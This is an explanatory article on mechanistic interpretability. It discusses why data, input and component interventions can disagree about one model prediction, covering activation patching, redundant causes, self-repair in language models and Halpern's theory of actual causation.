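# When data, input and component interventions disagree about one model prediction

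## Three kinds of intervention on one prediction, and what each one tests

A combined explanation of a machine-learning prediction attributes one output to three causes: the training data from which the model learned a behavior, the input feature that triggered the behavior, and the internal component that carried it out. A researcher can test each causal claim by changing the supposed cause and observing the output. The results often disagree. For example, disabling the component can flip the output, while a model retrained without the data that component supposedly learned from gives the same answer as before.

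The experiments can disagree even if the explanation is right and the retraining was done correctly. They act on different objects, and something can cause an effect that would have happened without it.

In an invented example, a classifier labels product reviews "positive" or "negative", and it labels one review "negative". The proposed explanation is that training on 40 mislabelled reviews made attention head H, a small unit inside the network, respond to a brand name. This review contains the name, and according to this explanation, H's response to it led to the "negative" label.

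The margin is the score of the predicted answer, "negative", minus the score of its rival, "positive". It starts at 2.0, and the prediction flips when it falls below zero. Replacing the brand name lowers the margin to -0.9, and disabling H lowers it to -1.0. Retraining without the 40 reviews gives a margin of 1.7 on average, and the answer stays "negative".

### Each test as a change in margin

The review is *x*, the training data is *D*, and the 40 suspect reviews are *S*. A training procedure *A*, started from a random seed *s*, turns the data into parameters θ = A(D; s). The margin m(θ, x) depends on the parameters and the review.

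An input intervention deletes or replaces part of the input while the model stays the same. With x′ for the review under its new brand name:

Δ(input) = m(θ, x′) − m(θ, x) = −0.9 − 2.0 = −2.9

A component intervention changes the activity of an internal part of the trained model while it runs. If h′ is the value that the experimenter forces on H:

Δ(component) = m(θ, x; H := h′) − m(θ, x) = −1.0 − 2.0 = −3.0

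A data intervention removes, reweights, adds or rewrites training examples and then trains the model again:

Δ(data) = average over s of [ m(A(D without S; s), x) − m(A(D; s), x) ]

That comes to 1.7 − 2.0 = −0.3, provided that 2.0 is also the average margin for models trained on all the data. This condition matters because margins vary between training runs even when the data stays the same.

The input and component formulas have the same θ on both sides of the minus sign, so those tests provide information about the model that made the prediction. The data formula compares different models, and any parameter may differ between them, including parameters that have nothing to do with brand names. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which traces the behaviour of models for tabular data back to their synthetic pretraining tasks, defines the effect of removing data in much the same way. It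 treats the effect as a property of the removal under a particular training algorithm, not as "an intrinsic influence value" of the examples. Removing the same 40 reviews may therefore have a larger or smaller effect under a different algorithm.

### How to switch off part of a network

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, turns each word or word fragment into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head weights the vectors at other positions in the text by their relevance and adds a result to the vector at its own position. Later layers take the sum as input. Ablating a head removes its contribution while the model runs, without permanently changing the model.

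Because the head's contribution is added separately, an experimenter can replace it with other numbers and let the rest of the calculation continue. This doesn't change the stored parameters, so the original model processes the next review.

An ablation removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for most parts of a network. They generally prefer to use a value from another input, a technique called activation patching. In their example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence with one part overwritten by its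 saved Louvre value and checks how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for each part shows where in the network the landmark affects the prediction.

The replacement value determines what the experiment tests. Zeroing a part removes everything it contributed, which could include the information that the sentence is in English or that it states a fact about a location. Using the part's value from the Louvre sentence preserves that information and changes only the landmark. An Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead keep the landmark and change the language, which would locate the parts that track language. Likewise, giving head H the value it has on the same review with another brand name would isolate its reaction to the name, whereas zeroing H would also remove whatever else it does for the classifier. The result "ablating H gives -1.0" is therefore incomplete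 without a description of what replaced H's value.

A component can also be a direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers spread across a whole vector. Networks can carry information along directions as well as in heads. If *v* is a direction of length one and *h* is the vector at some position, the dot product h·v measures how strongly *h* points along *v*. Experimenters can ablate the direction by subtracting (h·v)v from *h*, or steer the model along it by adding γv, where γ is a strength they choose.

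Steering adds something to the model's computation, whereas ablation removes something, and the two support different conclusions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that successful steering establishes a way to control the behaviour. Concluding that the model itself computes with that direction requires further evidence, such as evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of input and does not alter unrelated concepts. Pushing the review classifier along a "brand" direction until it answers "negative" would show that the direction can produce that answer, but not that it produced the original prediction.

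### The explanation as a chain of clauses

Taken apart, the explanation of the review contains three separate causal claims, or clauses:

- the data clause: the 40 reviews gave H its reaction to the brand name;
- the input clause: the brand name in this review activated H;
- the component clause: H's activity produced the answer "negative".

The names of the three tests suggest that each one checks the clause of the same name. Only the ablation does so neatly.

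| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Margin | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the brand name | the review | the trained model | 2.0 → -0.9 | the input and component clauses together, plus any route from the name to the answer that bypasses H |
| Ablate H | H's activity on this review | the review and the stored parameters | 2.0 → -1.0 | the component clause |
| Retrain without the 40 reviews | the training set, and with it potentially every parameter | the review and the training procedure | 2.0 → 1.7 on average | all three clauses, plus whatever the new model learned from the remaining data |

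Replacing the name and ablating H lower the margin by nearly the same amount, 2.9 and 3.0. This is consistent with the name acting through H but doesn't establish it, because another head might respond to the name while H responds to something else in the review. Recording H's activity before and after the replacement would test the input clause on its own. Giving H the value it takes under the other brand name, while keeping the original review as input, would measure how much of the name's effect passes through H.

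The data clause has the same problem, but worse. It is about how H formed, while the retraining experiment measured the final answer, two steps later. A more direct test would search the retrained models for any head that still responds to the name. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured heads directly and found that leaving out selected training samples held back the heads they were studying, while leaving out random samples made almost no difference. For the review classifier, the search has to cover the whole network, because the head in H's position after retraining may do a different job.

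Even if all three clauses are true, the answer "negative" doesn't necessarily depend on the 40 reviews, because dependence at each link in a chain doesn't guarantee dependence from one end to the other. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it.

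Mueller cites Joseph Halpern's sufficient conditions for C to depend on A when B depends on A and C depends on B: A can bring about every value B can take, and every causal route from A to C runs through B. A single head or neuron, as B, will rarely satisfy either condition, because many other units feed into it and many routes bypass it. A whole layer's vector might satisfy them, because everything has to pass through it, but citing "the entire vector at layer 12" explains little.

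So the 1.7 is consistent with each clause of the explanation. But a reader could easily take the explanation to also imply that the classifier would have called this review positive if those reviews had not been in the training set, and the 1.7 contradicts that.

Whether the 40 reviews *caused* the answer depends partly on what "caused" means. David Lewis's 1973 theory, still the standard starting point, defines causation as a chain of stepwise dependence, so an effect need not depend on its cause end to end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes both this definition and the objections to it. Lewis was willing to accept that causes in cases like the boulder's produce their surprising effects, but critics regard such cases as refutations. For someone working on the classifier, the purpose can determine which kind of dependence matters.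 An engineer deciding whether to delete the reviews needs to know whether the answer depends on them end to end, while an auditor who wants to know where H's habit came from needs the links.

### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and two stones

A cause is necessary for an effect, in the circumstances, if the effect would not have happened without it, and we test this by removing the cause. A cause is sufficient if supplying it is enough to produce the effect, and we test this by inserting it. All three numbers in the invented case come from removals, so they give evidence only about necessity.

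For components, activation patching can run in either direction. Noising copies a value from a run on an altered input into the normal run, to find what breaks the behaviour. Denoising copies a value from the normal run into the altered one, to find what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that the two directions can give different results. If C is active only when both A and B are, breaking either one breaks C, but restoring one alone does nothing. If C is active when either A or B is, restoring one is enough, but breaking one alone does nothing, so an experimenter who only ablates components one at a time will miss both A and B.

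*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026), a study of a fine-tuned model that separates malicious inputs from benign ones, patched groups of components to test sufficiency and ablated groups of heads to test necessity, using 293 input pairs. For each test, it reported the average shift in the decision score and the flip rate, which is how often the intervention changed the predicted label. The same distinction applies to margins, because an intervention can shift a score consistently but almost never flip a label.

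*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block network, that patching sufficiency and ablation necessity depend on different quantities, and that neither bounds the other without extra assumptions. In one construction, several components carry the same information. Patching in any one of them flips the output, but ablating any one moves the margin only half as far as a flip requires.

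Papers on input features define necessity and sufficiency differently. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures a feature's necessity by how often the output changes when only that feature is changed, and its sufficiency by how rarely the output changes when that feature is held fixed and everything else is varied. Both measures involve interventions in the sense used so far. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines the terms as probabilities over a reference set of inputs. Sufficiency is the probability of the outcome given that the factor is present, and necessity is the probability that the factor is present given the outcome, much like a classifier's precision and recall respectively.

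The two definitions of necessity can give very different results for the same feature. Very few of the reviews that the classifier calls negative will mention this brand, so the name is hardly necessary by the probability definition. But replacing the name in this review flipped the classifier's answer, so the name is necessary here by the other definition. If a report calls a feature "necessary" without giving the definition, readers can't tell which one applies.

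Tests of necessity are known to miss some causes. In the standard example, also Hall's, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, and either stone would break it by itself. If both stones strike at the same moment, this is overdetermination, in which two causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. If Suzy's stone breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there, this is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and keeps a backup from acting, but the backup takes over if the first cause is removed.

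In both stories, the bottle breaks if we remove either Suzy's or Billy's throw alone, and survives only if we remove both. Removing throws and checking whether the glass breaks therefore can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, where Billy's stone never touched the glass. To tell them apart, we have to look at what happened when both throws were left in place. In a trained network, an experimenter can do this by recording whether the suspected backup was active on the original run. This is harder with retraining, because the backup may be something the original model never had to learn from the other data.

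A network's output can change by degrees, unlike a bottle, which either breaks or doesn't. Lewis's later work also allowed for degrees, defining causal influence by whether, when and how an effect occurs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. By that definition, whatever lowers the margin from 2.0 to 1.7 has some influence even though the label doesn't change. But Mueller points out that graded measures can miss redundant causes too. If two neurons each drive a third close to its ceiling, removing one of them barely changes the third neuron's activity. Researchers also tend to turn graded effects back into yes-or-no answers by setting a threshold for which components to include in the explanation.

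A combined explanation is about one prediction, but many published intervention results are averages over many inputs. Joshi and colleagues separate the two using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which ranks observed correlations lowest, then the effects of interventions, then counterfactuals about a particular case. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. In their view, a claim that a component was necessary for one specific input is a counterfactual, and it requires a model of what stays fixed when the component changes. Mueller is less concerned about this, arguing that researchers have complete control over a network's computation and can run the alternative.

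Both have a point, but the tests differ. If the model is frozen and has no randomness, rerunning the same review with H set to h′ gives a definite answer for that review and that h′, though it is debatable whether h′ is the right way to represent "H not reacting". The data test has no such rerun, because nobody can remove 40 reviews from the training data of a model that has already made the prediction. The best available evidence is therefore an average over other models.

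### What the three kinds of attribution share

Three research communities developed these tests more or less separately. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that they have all been doing attribution on different objects. An attribution method scores each input feature, training example or component for its part in an output. The methods in all three fields rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations.

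Perturbation methods intervene directly. Occlusion covers part of an image with grey squares, leave-one-out training drops an example and retrains, and causal tracing corrupts a network's activity and then restores one part at a time. Gradient methods estimate the effects of interventions from the model's sensitivity to small changes, without carrying out each intervention. For example, the influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Linear methods run a sample of interventions and fit a weighted sum to the results. LIME does this for input features, datamodels for training examples, and COAR for components.

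The parallel is useful because a weakness in one column of that scheme is often worth looking for in the others. For example, perturbing one item at a time misses interactions between items, whether the items are pixels or training examples. But a shared technique does not make the scores comparable, so there is no reason to expect removing 40 reviews and removing one head to produce the same number. Zhang and colleagues note that input attribution leaves the parameters unchanged while leave-one-out retrains the model, and they list as future work the question of when attribution types "may support or contradict one another".

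More recent work brings these kinds of evidence closer together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the analysis of internal mechanisms alongside training-data attribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs built so that any stretch of its output can be traced to input words, internal concepts and training data.

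The input view adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path that starts from a blank, which the model learned during training to treat as missing text. In the concept view, a layer just before the output rebuilds the model's internal vector as a sum of concept contributions plus a remainder, so each output score splits into what each concept added and what the remainder added. This split is arithmetically exact at that layer, but, as the developers acknowledge, that doesn't guarantee that a concept's label describes everything the concept encodes. A user can also steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal activity.

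For the data view, Steerling-8B condenses a piece of its output into a vector and looks up the most similar passages among roughly 11 billion chunks of training text. Madsen and colleagues describe this as "similarity not causation" and do not estimate what would happen if a training example were removed. Even the similarity is somewhat indirect, because a separate model produced the vectors in the index and a learned projection has to translate Steerling's own vector before the search. In a check of the index with 1,000 chunks as queries, the search returned the query's own chunk among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the lookup works, but the check did not test whether the retrieved passages influenced the output.

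*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support what the model wrote, from contributive sources, which are training data that strongly influenced the model to write it. A passage retrieved for its similarity to the output may be either or neither, since a text can closely resemble an output and still contradict it.

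If the review classifier had a data view of this kind, it might well list the 40 mislabelled reviews at the top, because they mention the same brand. The list would be a reasonable place to start looking, but the data clause would still need its first removal test.

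## Redundant causes in the input and inside the model

Ablating a component that helped to produce an answer can leave the answer, and even the margin, unchanged. The usual reason is redundancy, since the two stone-throwing cases, overdetermination and preemption, can also arise inside a network.

### Two heads and a ceiling

Suppose that the review classifier has two heads that respond to the brand name, A and B, instead of the single head H. They add *a* and *b* to the score for "negative", but a later layer saturates, so the pair can never contribute more than 3. The rest of the review counts 1 towards "positive". The margin is then:

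margin = min(3, a + b) − 1

On this review, each head supplies 3. The sum is 6, the later layer caps this at 3, and the margin is 2. If we ablate A, the margin is min(3, 0 + 3) − 1, which is still 2, and ablating B gives the same result. Ablating both gives −1, and the prediction flips. Testing one head at a time therefore shows no effect for either, although ablating both lowers the margin by 3. The gradients for both heads are also zero, because the sum is far enough above the cap that a small change to either head doesn't change the margin.

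In a case of preemption, B responds to the brand name only if A's output is missing. On the original review, *a* is 3, *b* is 0 and the margin is 2. Ablating A switches B on, and the margin stays at 2. Ablating B also leaves the margin at 2, because *b* is already 0, and ablating both gives −1. These margins are the same as in the previous example, even though B contributed nothing to the original answer this time.

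| What the experimenter does | Overdetermination: both heads supply 3 | Preemption: B is silent until A is off |
|---|---|---|
| Original review, no change | 2 | 2 |
| Ablate A | 2 | 2 |
| Ablate B | 2 | 2 |
| Ablate both | −1 | −1 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its original value | 2 | −1 |
| Review without the brand name, no change | −1 | −1 |
| Same review, with A's original value put in | 2 | 2 |
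| Same review, with B's original value put in | 2 | −1 |

As with the stones, the ablations in the first four rows can't distinguish the two explanations. B's value on the original run can, because it is 3 in one and 0 in the other.

### How many causes do single tests miss?

Mueller argues that any method that intervenes on one component at a time has this weakness and probably misses a good deal as a result. Researchers can prune trained networks, or distil them into smaller ones, with little loss of performance, which suggests that many components are redundant. Redundant components can also detect different things. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both make the model more likely to name a country. The two can look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, and telling them apart takes more varied inputs.

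The two heads also illustrate Mueller's reply, in the previous section, to the objection that effects in networks come in degrees. If B supplied 2 instead of 3, ablating A would lower the margin from 2 to 1, while ablating B would still leave it unchanged. A search with a cut-off of 1.5 would discard both heads.

Mueller rejects another objection, that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many combinations to test, because the misses may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, explanations will consistently leave out those kinds.

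Mueller admitted that the argument had a gap. By 2024, researchers had found preemption in large language models, but nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in them. Mueller thought that the effects of most joint causes in a network add up, so each cause has a measurable effect.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since come close to filling the gap. They studied circuits (sets of connections that together perform a task) in GPT-2 small, a small, early language model. They sorted the connections into AND and OR gates, as in the toy circuits in the previous section, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. They searched for connections once by removal and once by restoration, then labelled a connection AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did.

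They then removed one or two connections into the same part, 30 times for each part, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing a single OR connection changed them little, while removing two ADDER connections changed them much more than removing one. Almost all the connections into OR gates came from heads that earlier research had assigned the same function.

Because these experiments cut connections rather than whole heads, they would have done little to trigger a backup that activates when another head is silenced. This makes preemption a less likely explanation for the OR gates. But the labels depend on cut-offs and on how many connections each search keeps, and the results are averages over a task. The results also support Mueller's guess about addition, since ADDER gates contributed significantly more to the output than the other two types.

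OR gates also help explain why circuit studies disagree. A search that needs only one of several OR connections may keep the last one it reaches, or one that depends on its random starting values. Two studies of the same model could then name different heads without either being wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the circuit a researcher finds can also depend on the altered input and the patching method. It leaves open whether circuits built from learned features are any closer to unique than those built from heads and layers.

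Not every behaviour has a spare circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and lifeless things, in four models and then searched for backups. The researchers removed from each model the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 for reproducing the full model's behaviour, then ran the same search on what remained. The best replacement circuits scored near zero. Because the search was for compact circuits, it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections. Still, the result is a reason not to assume redundancy whenever an ablation fails.

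### Self-repair

Preemption has a longer history in language models, where it is called self-repair. Later parts of a network make up for a part that an experimenter has disabled. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described the first known example, in GPT-2 small. The model has to supply "John" after a text saying that John and Mary went to the store and that Mary gave a bottle of milk to someone. According to the study, the model identifies the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that is left. Heads called name movers perform the last step. Other heads, called backup name movers, normally don't do this but take over when an experimenter disables the regular ones.

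McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's score, excluding any response from later parts of the network. The total effect is the change in that score when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. They ablated each layer by substituting its values from 15 other prompts.

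The total effect of ablating a layer should be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of something they may need. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. One reason was that a later attention layer contributed more than it had before, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. The other was that some late layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced it. In the middle layers, where these reactions were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how the ablated network differed from the intact one.

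The 2022 study suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain every case. They suggested that ordinary training might sometimes break components by accident and so reward robustness, but they had no direct evidence for this.

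It would be convenient to use the 70% as a correction factor and multiply up the effect of every ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found too much variation for that. They ablated individual heads in several families of models, on ordinary text instead of a narrow set of facts. For Pythia-1B, this meant a million tokens (words or word fragments) from the model's own training set. Their measure is:

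self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Averaged over many tokens, self-repair was partial for numerous heads in the later layers. On single tokens, repair for the same head could range from almost none to more than the head had contributed, in which case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one prediction, and the experimenter has to measure self-repair on the prediction that the combined explanation is about.

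Some of the repair involves no backup at all. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides its last vector by a scaling factor, *S*, which grows with the vector's length. Ablating a helpful head usually shortens the vector. The new factor, *S′*, is then smaller, and dividing by it enlarges everything that is left:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

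If the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 rather than −0.5. Rescaling has restored nearly 0.2, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 in about 91% of cases when the replacement came from other text, and in all cases when the replacement was zero.

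McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced another part of the repair in the John-and-Mary task. One head in GPT-2 small lowers a word's score if the word has already appeared in the text and earlier layers are predicting it. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of a second "love". In the milk sentence, it lowers the score of "John", the right answer. Ablating the three main name movers weakened the prediction of "John", so the head suppressed it less. The researchers compared each later head's contribution to the margin before and after the ablation, and found that this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the total recovery. The backup heads worked by a different mechanism.

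A head that starts suppressing less isn't really a backup cause, because it never supplies "John". Someone who assumes that a surviving answer must have a second source could look for one that doesn't exist.

Preemption may also be easier to detect than the invented case suggests. Mueller writes that ablation would find the original cause and miss only the backup, which is true when the backup is partial. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if later parts make up for 70% of an effect, the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to see. In the invented case, ablating A shows no effect because B replaces it completely.

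### When the model recovers from an edited input

Inputs can contain redundant causes too. If a review mentions the brand twice, deleting one mention may have no effect. The rest of the input can also imply what is missing, as "2, 4, 8, 10" implies the missing 6.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested how such damage affects models' predictions. They trained two small transformers only on undamaged number sequences, then overwrote 10% to 90% of the positions and checked whether the models still predicted the right next number. They also tested five existing language models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words or added irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but the models often still answered correctly.

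To locate the recovery, the researchers ran a model on the damaged input and restored values from the undamaged run one position at a time. In the first layer of the larger number model, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. A few layers later, restoring an intact position had the larger effect, and by the end nearly all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. Disabling all eight heads in any one layer left accuracy close to normal on average, so ablating heads within a single layer would not have revealed a component responsible for the recovery.

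Garg and Beck distinguish this from self-repair after an ablation, because here the experimenter changes the input and leaves the network intact. They count a case as repaired whenever the damaged input still produces the correct answer, which probably includes some cases where the damaged words were never needed. The input clause of an explanation is ambiguous in the same way. If an edit doesn't change the answer, either the edited feature didn't matter or the rest of the input made up for it. The experimenter can check for the second possibility by also removing the suspected substitutes.

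A simple classifier that read only the first block's activity on the damaged prompt predicted failure with an average AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Which component was the actual cause?

When one layer does the work and another would have stepped in, McGrath and colleagues ask which of them is responsible for the output. They suggest looking to the theory of actual causality, which is about the causes of a particular event, not general tendencies. Joseph Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives the version that recent work on neural networks uses. A set of variables X, with the values it actually had, is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

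1. X had those values and the outcome occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if X had taken other values while some set of other variables, W, kept the values it actually had. W may be empty.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Under the second condition, unlike in plain removal, we may stop other variables from reacting to the change, but only by holding them at their actual values.

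Suppose the outcome is the answer "negative" and each of the two heads supplies either 0 or 3. In the overdetermined case, setting *a* to 0 leaves the margin at 2 whether or not we hold *b* at 3, so A alone is not a cause, and neither is B alone. Setting both to 0 flips the prediction, and no smaller set does, so the pair {A, B} is the cause and each head is part of it. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under this definition.

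In the preemption case, we set *a* to 0 and hold *b* at its actual value of 0. The margin falls to −1, so A is a cause by itself. Changing B from 0 to 3 doesn't flip the answer, and the pair fails the third condition because A alone is enough, so B is not part of any cause. This matches the intuition that a backup that never acted didn't produce the answer.

Whether B is a cause by itself depends on the restriction to 0 and 3. A real head can also contribute a negative value. If *b* could be −3, changing B alone would bring the sum to 0 in the overdetermined case and flip the prediction, so B would be a cause by itself. Anyone who applies the definition to a network has to decide which alternative values are fair, much as an ablation requires a choice of replacement.

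Unequal contributions cause another difficulty. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Withholding Julie's dose would have saved Bob, so Julie alone is the cause. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane would also be part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options.

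The same thing happens with heads. Suppose that A contributes 3 to the margin and B contributes 0.5. Ablating A gives a margin of −0.5, so A alone is the cause, although B was pushing in the same direction. If B contributes 1.5 instead, ablating A leaves a margin of 0.5, and B becomes part of the cause again. Whether a list of Halpern causes includes B therefore depends on whether its contribution is above or below 1, so reporting the contributions as well is useful.

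Computing these causes is hard because the number of possible sets grows exponentially. The algorithm in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output for whole groups of possibilities and discards any group that can't change the prediction, so it doesn't have to check each set separately. It found every minimal cause in problems with up to 28 yes-or-no variables, within three minutes per prediction. In the paper's experiments, 68.7% of predictions had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that names just one will often be incomplete.

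Their variables are input features, such as an applicant's income and expenses, and the method requires a model of how these features affect each other. In a case study on the US food assistance programme, ignoring those relationships more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the model. A network specifies how its heads affect each other, so nobody has to guess those relationships. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, all with continuous outputs, which makes the problem much larger than one with 28 yes-or-no variables.

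Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) give up the exhaustive search in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. Their example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Changing only her gender wouldn't get her the loan, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her for that. Changing only her credit wouldn't help either, so editing one input at a time misses the cause. But if we change her gender and hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause.

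Halpern's definition requires the outcome to depend on a candidate cause under at least one choice of variables to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues sample many such choices and average the results to give each candidate a graded score. The scores agreed with the exact theory in all ten of their checks on simple models, which included overdetermination and preemption. The method also worked on problems too large for exact enumeration, but sampling can miss a dependence that appears only under a rare choice of fixed variables.

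### Finding redundant causes in practice

The obvious remedy is to ablate components together. But GPT-2 small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical even in a small model. Mueller points out that preemption is easier to search for, because researchers can ablate a component they have already found and see which others begin to matter. With overdetermination, they have no such component to start from. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Given the results on OR gates, it may help to start with heads that appear to do the same job.

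Joint ablations need a control that ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads, because disabling enough of any network will change its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that general damage can resemble a specific effect on the margin, because an overall loss of confidence also lowers confidence in the predicted answer. They recommend checking the scores of the individual answers as well as the difference between them.

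To test for preemption, the experimenter can ablate a component while holding the later parts at their original values. In the invented case, this reveals A's contribution, with a margin of −1. The method directly applies Halpern's second condition, and the direct effects in the self-repair studies rely on the same idea. It doesn't help with overdetermination, where B's original value is enough to preserve the answer. Holding later parts fixed can also combine values that would never occur together in a normal run.

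For overdetermination, restoration is more useful than removal. As the previous section described, removal misses components in OR-like circuits, but restoration misses components in AND-like ones. In a slightly more realistic example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the combination. When the model is run on random words, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Removal finds both the head and the neuron.

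Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of search and combine the results. The circuits found from different random starts were then more similar than those found by removal alone. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better, and the researchers describe the benefit as mainly theoretical. The benefit is more concrete for a single disputed prediction, because a head that passes the restoration test but fails the removal test is a good candidate for a joint ablation.

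Mueller would go further and count a component as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if injecting a high activation into it produces the behaviour. This identifies more redundant causes, but it also includes backups that never acted. In the preemption case, forcing B to 3 on a review without the brand name gives "negative", so B would qualify. Setting B to 0, its value on the original review, changes nothing. The second experiment is the right one for explaining a particular past prediction.

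### Disabled neurons and a surviving picture

Researchers can also conclude too much from an ablation that succeeds. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given their original captions. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible. Their method, NeMo, selects neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorised caption and switches them off until the copying stops. It then switches them back on, first by layer and then individually, and identifies as responsible only those whose return brings the copying back.

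For exact copies, the method selected a median of four neurons per caption, and for 28 captions a single neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons reduced the similarity between the generated image and the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. This is strong evidence for a component clause about the original caption. The second stage also guards against redundancy among the selected neurons by testing whether each one can restore the copying while the others are off.

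After NeMo's intervention on those neurons, the model can still produce memorised pictures from other inputs. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes both lead researchers from the NeMo study, showed this by searching for such inputs. After the intervention, the model still reproduced 20% of the memorised pictures from their original captions in at least one of ten attempts. With the new inputs, it reproduced 99%. A long enough search can force a model to produce almost any picture, so the researchers limited its length and ran the same search on pictures that the model had not memorised. The model almost never produced close copies of those.

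The inputs that worked were widely scattered, and many were far from the original caption. Inputs that led to the same picture differed in the activations they caused about as much as the captions of different memorised pictures did. When run on several of these inputs for one picture, NeMo selected partly different neurons in the first layer it searches, where it usually finds most of them.

NeMo's own results had already suggested this. Two neurons accounted for 17% of the exactly memorised captions, and one of them was involved in several different podcast covers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a neuron stores a particular picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out.

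The ablation result still shows that the copying depended on those few neurons when the model was given the original caption. It doesn't show that disabling them removes what the model learned from the training picture, or that it is equivalent to never having trained on that picture. To remove the pictures more thoroughly, Kowalczuk and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters, training it to respond to many of the newly found inputs with similar but not identical images. After that, the same kind of search recovered only 2% of the memorised pictures.

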